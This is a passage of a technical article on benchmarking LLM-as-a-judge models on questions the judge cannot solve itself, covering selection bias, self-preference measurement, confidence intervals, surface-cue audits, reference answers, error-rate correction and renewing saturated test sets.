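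GPT-4o presumably had a similar handicap in the original benchmark, which makes its published score hard to compare with Claude's. Claude led by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed by 9.1 on its own. If each model's handicap is a fixed number of points, the two handicaps add up to 16.8, but we can't tell from these four scores how much of that total belongs to each model. If each handicap were 8.4 points, the two judges would be about level without the handicaps, and Claude's lead in the original benchmark would come entirely from GPT-4o's. If only Claude had a handicap, its lead would be real.

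GPT-4o scored 2.7 points lower on Claude's pairs than on its own, even though it no longer had to judge its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude is the stronger reasoner and writes pairs that are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but the change in subject mix accounts for about 1.2 points of the drop, and the rest is well within the sampling error of a 270-pair set.

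Tan and colleagues say that the bias affects only the model that wrote the responses, and that the other models they tested showed similar performance gaps on both sets. But close relatives of the selecting model may be affected too. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models that resemble them. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with a pretrained model hurt separately trained versions of the same model. Nearly all fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. They also looked at ANLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was that model in two of the three rounds, and it scored well below chance on the examples from those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance.

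### One filter for every judge, or one for each

To avoid favouring any judge, developers could test each one on the questions it fails. But the judges would then face different questions, and a weak judge's test would include many that are only moderately difficult.

Suppose a set has 500 easy questions, 300 medium ones and 200 hard ones. A strong judge solves the easy and medium questions, and a weak judge solves only the easy ones. Both judge 95% of the pairs correctly when they can solve the question. When they can't, they are equally good at checking: either would judge 75% of medium pairs and 55% of hard pairs correctly. The result of the comparison depends entirely on the filter:

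| Questions in the test | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's own failures | 55% | 67% |
| The strong judge's failures | 55% | 55% |
| The weak judge's failures | 79% | 67% |

When each judge is tested on the questions it can't solve, the weak judge scores higher, but only because its unsolved questions are easier. When both are tested on the questions the weak judge can't solve, the strong judge scores higher because it can solve most of them. The two judges' equal skill at checking is visible only when both are tested on the questions the strong judge can't solve, and this test works here because the weak judge can't solve any of those questions either.

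In practice, a weak judge will usually solve some questions that a strong one misses, so a test made of the strong judge's failures puts the strong judge at a disadvantage, as with Claude's pairs in JudgeBench. To compare judges on work that none of them could have done, developers can restrict the test to questions that all of them fail. Such a test is small, though, and has an even higher share of wrong labels. If 20 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled and five judges fail the same 8% of the sound ones, about a fifth of the questions that all five fail are mislabelled, compared with 9% for a single judge that solves 80%.

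Another option is to let a group of different models select the questions. Phang and colleagues suggest this as a way to spread the penalty across models, but add that it would cost much more to run and would still favour examples on which people disagree. If the selecting models are not among the judges or closely related to them, no judge is tested on questions chosen because it got them wrong. But each judge will still solve some of the questions, so developers need to measure its solve rate on the final set.

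If developers want to know whether a particular judge can check work beyond its own ability, they should test it on questions it answered incorrectly. Scores from these tests don't show which of two judges is better.

### Failures that look like self-preference

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses over those of other models. Researchers often measure it by counting how often a judge votes for its own response when that response is the worse of a pair. On questions with definite answers, these pairs come from questions that the judge got wrong and another model got right. The measurement therefore uses the judge's unsolved subset, where many wrong verdicts may be unrelated to who wrote the responses.

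A judge that doesn't know which of two answers is right and guesses will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and for anyone else's wrong answer just as often. A researcher who expects an unbiased judge never to vote for its own wrong answer will mistake this guessing for a strong self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the wrong response. They kept the question and the better response, and replaced the judge's own worse response with one from another model that had also lost to the better response. They then compared the probability of a vote for the worse response in the two cases:

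excess = P(vote for the judge's own worse response) − P(vote for another model's worse response).

They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. These are four of the results, on competition mathematics (MATH500) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU):

| Judge | Dataset | Questions | Vote for its own wrong response | Excess |
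|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 119 | 33.9% | −5.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

Llama 3.1 8B did not favour its own wrong solutions. It voted for them about a third of the time, and for other models' wrong solutions slightly more often. Llama 3.3 70B did favour its own answers, but the 65.4% falls only to about 42% when another model wrote the wrong response.

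The Llama 3.3 70B result also matters for tests on unsolved questions. The judge picks the right response about 35% of the time when the wrong responses are its own, which seems worse than guessing, and about 58% of the time when they come from other models. Developers who keep only the questions a judge failed and reuse its failed attempts as the wrong responses will therefore get a much lower score than those who take the wrong responses from elsewhere.

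Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the judges' difficulty with the questions accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and that about half of the earlier results lose statistical significance. The 89.6% appears to be a plain average of the relative reductions from 50 of the experiments. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong responses over its own. Capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, which does not change the conclusion.

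Seven of the eleven judges tested on MMLU, including all five Qwen2.5 models, still showed a significant preference for their own answers. The preference tended to be stronger in larger models. The estimates are least certain for strong judges because they fail few questions, and the figure for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from only 20 failed questions.

The remaining excess could arise without a judge recognising its own work, because a judge that solves the question again while judging may repeat its mistake and prefer any response that contains it. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only responses from other models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so a shared final answer probably isn't the whole explanation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*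 (2026) describes two other explanations from earlier work that remain open: judges may recognise their own text, or may favour any text that is predictable to them, as their own usually is.

Self-preference also appears in a test that doesn't depend on the judge's failures. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked each other's answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answer 0.32 to 2.94 ranks higher than the other judges did. But the result depends on the measure. One judge ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers, yet it had the most negative bias of all the judges on a measure that compares raw scores.

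## Reporting, checking and renewing a selected test set

What a score of 57% on a filtered set means depends on which model selected the items, how many of the questions the judge can still solve, and how many verdicts the judge gave on each pair. Developers know these details when they build the set, but readers usually can't work them out afterwards.

### What to report

Here is what a full report might contain for an invented set of response pairs:

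| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Original pool | 2,000 questions with answers that a program can mark |
| Selecting model and rule | Model M; keep questions it solves in at most 4 of 16 attempts |
| Share removed | 80%, leaving 400 questions with one pair each |
| Scoring rule | Two verdicts per pair, one in each order; both must be right |
| Questions this judge solves | 150 pairs, 93% right (±4 points) |
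| Questions this judge doesn't solve | 250 pairs, 58% right (±6 points) |

The judge's overall score of 71% does not match its score on either subset. The share of questions removed matters because it shows how little of the original pool the hard result covers. Here, the 58% score comes from 250 of the 2,000 questions, or one in eight.

The scoring rule needs its own line because papers still use different ones. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives a JudgeBench score of 48.0% for Nemotron-30B-A3B, a model trained to judge, and counts a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders of the responses. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders and picks the response with the higher average. Scores under these two rules can't be compared directly.

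For judges that mark single responses, developers should report sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy in each subset. All three depend on how strict the judge is. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that comparing two judges at their default thresholds means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. It recommends asking for a graded score and applying several thresholds to it. A developer can then compare the two judges' specificity when both accept, say, 90% of correct responses.

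#### Intervals

With n independent items and an accuracy of a, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n).

For 350 pairs at 57%, the formula gives ±5 points. For a category of 42 pairs, it gives ±15, so a score of 57% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 42% to 72%. The formula is unreliable near 100%. For example, o3-mini judged all 42 of JudgeBench's coding pairs correctly, and the formula would give that score an interval of zero width, although a judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 42 right about one time in twenty.

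Several pairs from one question also contain less information than the same number from different questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy against trusted labels, with intervals that account for pairs sharing a question. Suppose a set has 500 pairs, five from each of 100 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the accuracy estimate is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be if the verdicts were independent, and an interval of ±4.4 points becomes ±7.6.

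A report comparing two judges on the same pairs should give a confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy. If only judge A is right on 30 of 350 pairs and only judge B is right on 15, A leads by 4.3 ± 3.7 percentage points. The judges' separate intervals of ±5 points would overlap, which could hide a real difference.

The same paper warns against replacing accuracy with a reliability coefficient such as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a test vary together. Clustered errors can raise alpha, so the judge with the higher alpha may be less accurate. Other reliability coefficients divide the variance in response quality by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the quality variance is 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.8. If a filter leaves only responses of similar quality, with a variance of 1, reliability falls to 0.5 even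 though the judge and its error variance haven't changed.

### Testing for surface cues

A judge may do well on unsolved questions because something other than correctness reveals the label. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such cues in three benchmarks that ask a judge which step or which agent caused a failure. In one of them, Who&When Pro, the builders created failures by injecting an error into one step of an agent's run. Finding the faulty step should require a judge to compare it with earlier ones. For instance, an agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows it never found the book.

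Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step at a time, so it could not compare steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of the 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 59% of the first system's 311 runs. In all but one of those 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, because the procedure that injected the error left the later steps without reasoning.

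The same test works for response pairs. Developers train a classifier on the two responses without the question, or only on features such as length and formatting, and test it on pairs from questions it hasn't seen. It should score about 50%. If it scores 65%, a judge's 65% on the same pairs is no evidence that the judge checked the responses. The test is especially useful for pairs with planted errors and pairs whose correct response a person wrote or edited.

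A successful classifier shows that a cue exists, but not that the judge uses it. To test this, Xu and Gao moved the cue by adding task-related reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored nearly 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points.

They also scored judges on the items that the classifier got wrong. Suppose the classifier and the judge are each right on 130 of 200 pairs. If the judge is right on 45 of the 70 pairs that the classifier missed, it does as well where the cue misleads as elsewhere. If it is right on only 10 of them, it is probably following the cue. This score should be reported with the number of items that the classifier got right and the judge missed. In one set of video runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that always guessing "the last step" missed, but it missed 39 that the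 guess found.

None of these checks is conclusive. Xu and Gao point out that a careful reader may be able to spot the mistake from the faulty step alone. In that case, the classifier has found real evidence of the mistake. A classifier that fails may be too crude to find the cue.

### Running the judge again with a reference answer

A judge may score low on unsolved questions because it doesn't know the answers or for another reason, such as a confusing prompt. Developers can separate the two by giving the judge a trusted answer and running the same items again. If its accuracy rises from 55% to 95%, it lacked the answers, but if accuracy rises only to 65%, most of the errors have another cause. *No Free Labels* used human-written reference answers for this purpose.

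Subramanian ran a large version of this check on JudgeBench with 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% when given a reference answer. The weakest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, so not having the answer accounts for about two thirds of its errors. But GPT-5.6 wrote the references and scored 93.1% as a judge with reasoning, so its mistakes may have limited the other models' scores. To diagnose a judge's errors, a developer would do better to use the trusted answers that supplied the labels as references.

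References can also make judges less accurate, as the ground truth did in some cases in *AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark of 3,808 tasks in which agents call software tools.

#### Judges that override the reference

The check assumes that the judge accepts the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and telling 13 judges to grade by the reference. In one version, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, so a goalkeeper's name might be replaced with the name of someone who never played football. A judge that followed instructions would accept responses that match the new reference and reject the rest.

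| Judge (science questions, random replacement) | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges failed mostly by rejecting responses that matched the new reference. The drop was larger for well-known people and for facts that never change, about which a judge's beliefs are presumably firmest. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.

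On an unsolved question, a correct reference contradicts the judge's own answer, so the judge may disregard it. One experiment suggests that this risk is smaller than the table implies. Lee, Hwang and colleagues took questions that each judge had answered wrongly and replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. They see this as a sign that judges follow references they agree with. But it also means that the judges followed correct references that contradicted them about equally well, perhaps because they were unsure of their own answers. Strict solve-rate filters favour questions on which the judge is confidently wrong, so the risk may be greater on a filtered set.

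Developers can check for this problem by counting how often the judge rejects a response whose final answer is identical to the reference. If this happens often, a low score with references is weak evidence of whether the judge could have marked the responses.

### Correcting scores with the judge's error rates

Developers sometimes take a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a test set and use them to correct the scores it gives elsewhere. Let p be the share of a model's responses that the judge accepts, q₁ its sensitivity, q₀ its specificity, and θ the share that are really correct. Rearranging Collot and colleagues' formula for the success rate that a judge reports gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

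θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 78% of a model's responses and has a sensitivity of 0.9. If its specificity is also 0.9, the true share of correct responses is 0.68/0.8 = 85%. If a developer instead uses a specificity of 0.5, measured on a hard set, the formula gives 0.28/0.4 = 70% from the same verdicts.

The correction still works if the share of correct responses differs between the two sets. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues require the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both, and a filter for unsolved questions usually changes at least one of them. Where the error rates depend on some property of the item, they advise estimating them separately for each group, correcting each group and then averaging. The solved and unsolved subsets are natural groups for this, as in the following invented example:

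| Questions | Share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Responses accepted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the judge | 80% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86.5% | 90% |
| Not solved | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62.0% | 40% |
| All | 100% | – | – | 81.6% | 80% |

Applying the unsolved subset's error rates to all the questions would give (0.816 − 0.5)/0.3 = 105%, which is impossible. In a less extreme case, the result could be just as wrong but look reasonable.

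#### When the judge is close to guessing

The formula divides by Youden's J, which is near zero for a judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An error of two points in p shifts the corrected score by 2.5 points when J is 0.8 and by 20 points when J is 0.1. Correction is therefore least reliable on the unsolved questions, where the judge makes the most errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that J can also vary with the model being judged. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two, with intervals, before relying on any corrected comparison.

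#### How many labels a judge can save

Every correction needs some trusted labels, and a weak judge can't replace many of them. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) considers developers who label a few of a model's responses and have a judge mark any number of others. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, an unbiased method can make the labels equivalent to at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many.

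They then prove that if the judge's marks agree with the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half. In that case, the judge can save at most half of the labels. For example, if the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and the model is right 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.39, so 100 labels used with the judge are worth at most 164 without it. If the model is right half the time, the limit rises to 278.

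In the experiments, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering, because a judge can then be right more often than the model it grades. On questions the judge cannot answer itself, evaluators would have to show that this is the case before assuming the limit doesn't apply.

### How quickly the questions run out

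These are Subramanian's scores for four commercial judges on JudgeBench and on a sample of 300 questions from RewardBench 2, in percent:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 88.5 |

The best published JudgeBench score in early 2025 was about 81%, but that score counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, so part of the increase since then comes from more lenient scoring. Even so, Opus 5.5 misjudges only about 19 of the 350 pairs, and if 2% of the labels are wrong, seven of those 19 could be faults in the benchmark. JudgeBench can still separate cheap judges from strong ones, but it can no longer rank the strongest. Stanford AIMS Lab's benchmark database still lists JudgeBench as unsaturated,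 although its *RewardBench* entry gives that older benchmark the status "saturated".

Source questions also become too easy as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026.

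These two figures come from different sets, so they don't measure progress exactly. On the corrected set, Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists 22% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and a best score of 100%. A developer would have about 34 unsolved problems for testing GPT-5 as a judge, but only one for testing GPT-6 Astra.

Judges have more room to improve on some kinds of judging. On the hard tasks in AgentJudgeBench, all the judges levelled off at 77% to 82% without the ground truth. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.855 at deciding whether proofs pass (interval 0.805 to 0.900). These scores don't show whether the judges could have solved the problems themselves.

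### Ways to renew a set

| Method | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the same pool again with a newer model | Cheap, since the answers already exist | Few questions remain, and more of them have wrong labels |
| Collect new responses to the same questions | Mistakes resemble those of current models | The judge may be able to solve the questions |
| Plant errors in new responses | Almost unlimited supply | The editing may leave cues |
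| Write new expert questions or hide new texts | The judge is unlikely to have seen the answers | Expert labels are expensive, and hidden texts test only missing information |

*ActuBench* (2026), a set of actuarial problems, uses the first method and keeps the 100 items that current models miss most often. Selecting items with several models would spread the penalty among them, but their errors overlap, so they count as fewer models than they appear to be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Grok judge on RewardBench. Three judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Leading models share fewer errors with open-weight models than models within either group share with each other, so a panel that mixes the two groups is the better choice.

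Replacing old responses with new ones matters most for fine-tuned judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of responses from older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, all nine combinations of model and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A score on old pairs will therefore overstate how well such a judge grades current models. The judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, which is a reason to replace the questions as well as the responses.

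*RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one is deliberately worse. Its ratings of 21 leading judges span nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, so the test is far from saturated. But it relies on planted flaws, and planted flaws revealed the answers in the agent runs that Xu and Gao examined. Developers who renew a set this way should repeat the surface-cue test on every new version.

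However developers renew a test set, they should run a few unchanged judges on both the old and new versions. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a drop in scores means that the test became harder or that the newer judges are worse. Subramanian did this with four decision models on JudgeBench's two sets. They scored between 81.1% and 84.6% on the pairs from GPT-4o, and between 73.7% and 78.3% on those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second set was five to nine points harder for these judges, none of which was used to select either set.
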